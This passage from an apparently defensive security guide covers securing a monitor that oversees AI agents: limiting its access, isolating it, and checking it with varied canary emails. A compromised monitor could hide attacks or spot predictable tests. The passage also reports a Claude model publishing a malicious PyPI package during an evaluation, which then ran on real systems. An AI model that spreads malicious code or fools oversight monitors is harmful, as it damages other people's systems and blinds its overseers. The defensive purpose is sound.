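Preparation shortens this work. Paulsen recommends running builds in environments that are deleted after each job, with credentials that expire within an hour. The office could also keep a list of every credential each component can reach and how to cancel it, so that nobody has to compile one during an attack.

### What the monitor can reach

A monitor may read every message and tool call and have permission to suspend agents. It is therefore a trusted component, and an attacker who controls it could read the office's mail or hide other attacks.

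Sharma's *Anthropic Incident* (2026) describes a malicious package that a Claude model published on PyPI during a security evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. A scanner that runs suspicious code needs to do so in isolation, away from its own credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the malicious releases of LiteLLM to a token exposed through the compromised scanner Trivy.

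The office can limit its monitor's access. The monitor should run on its own machine, partly because malware like the agent-framework stealer can read other programs' credentials on a machine it infects. It should receive copies of the records with the secrets removed. It may need permission to pause a tool, but not to send mail, change the policy or grant access. An attacker could still trigger false alarms to stop the office's work, so a person needs a separate way to restart a paused tool.

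The office also needs to check that the monitor still works. Someone could regularly try to send a harmless email to an unapproved address that the office owns, and confirm that an alarm arrives by a route the monitor doesn't control. The address and timing should vary, because a compromised monitor could recognize a predictable test and report only that.
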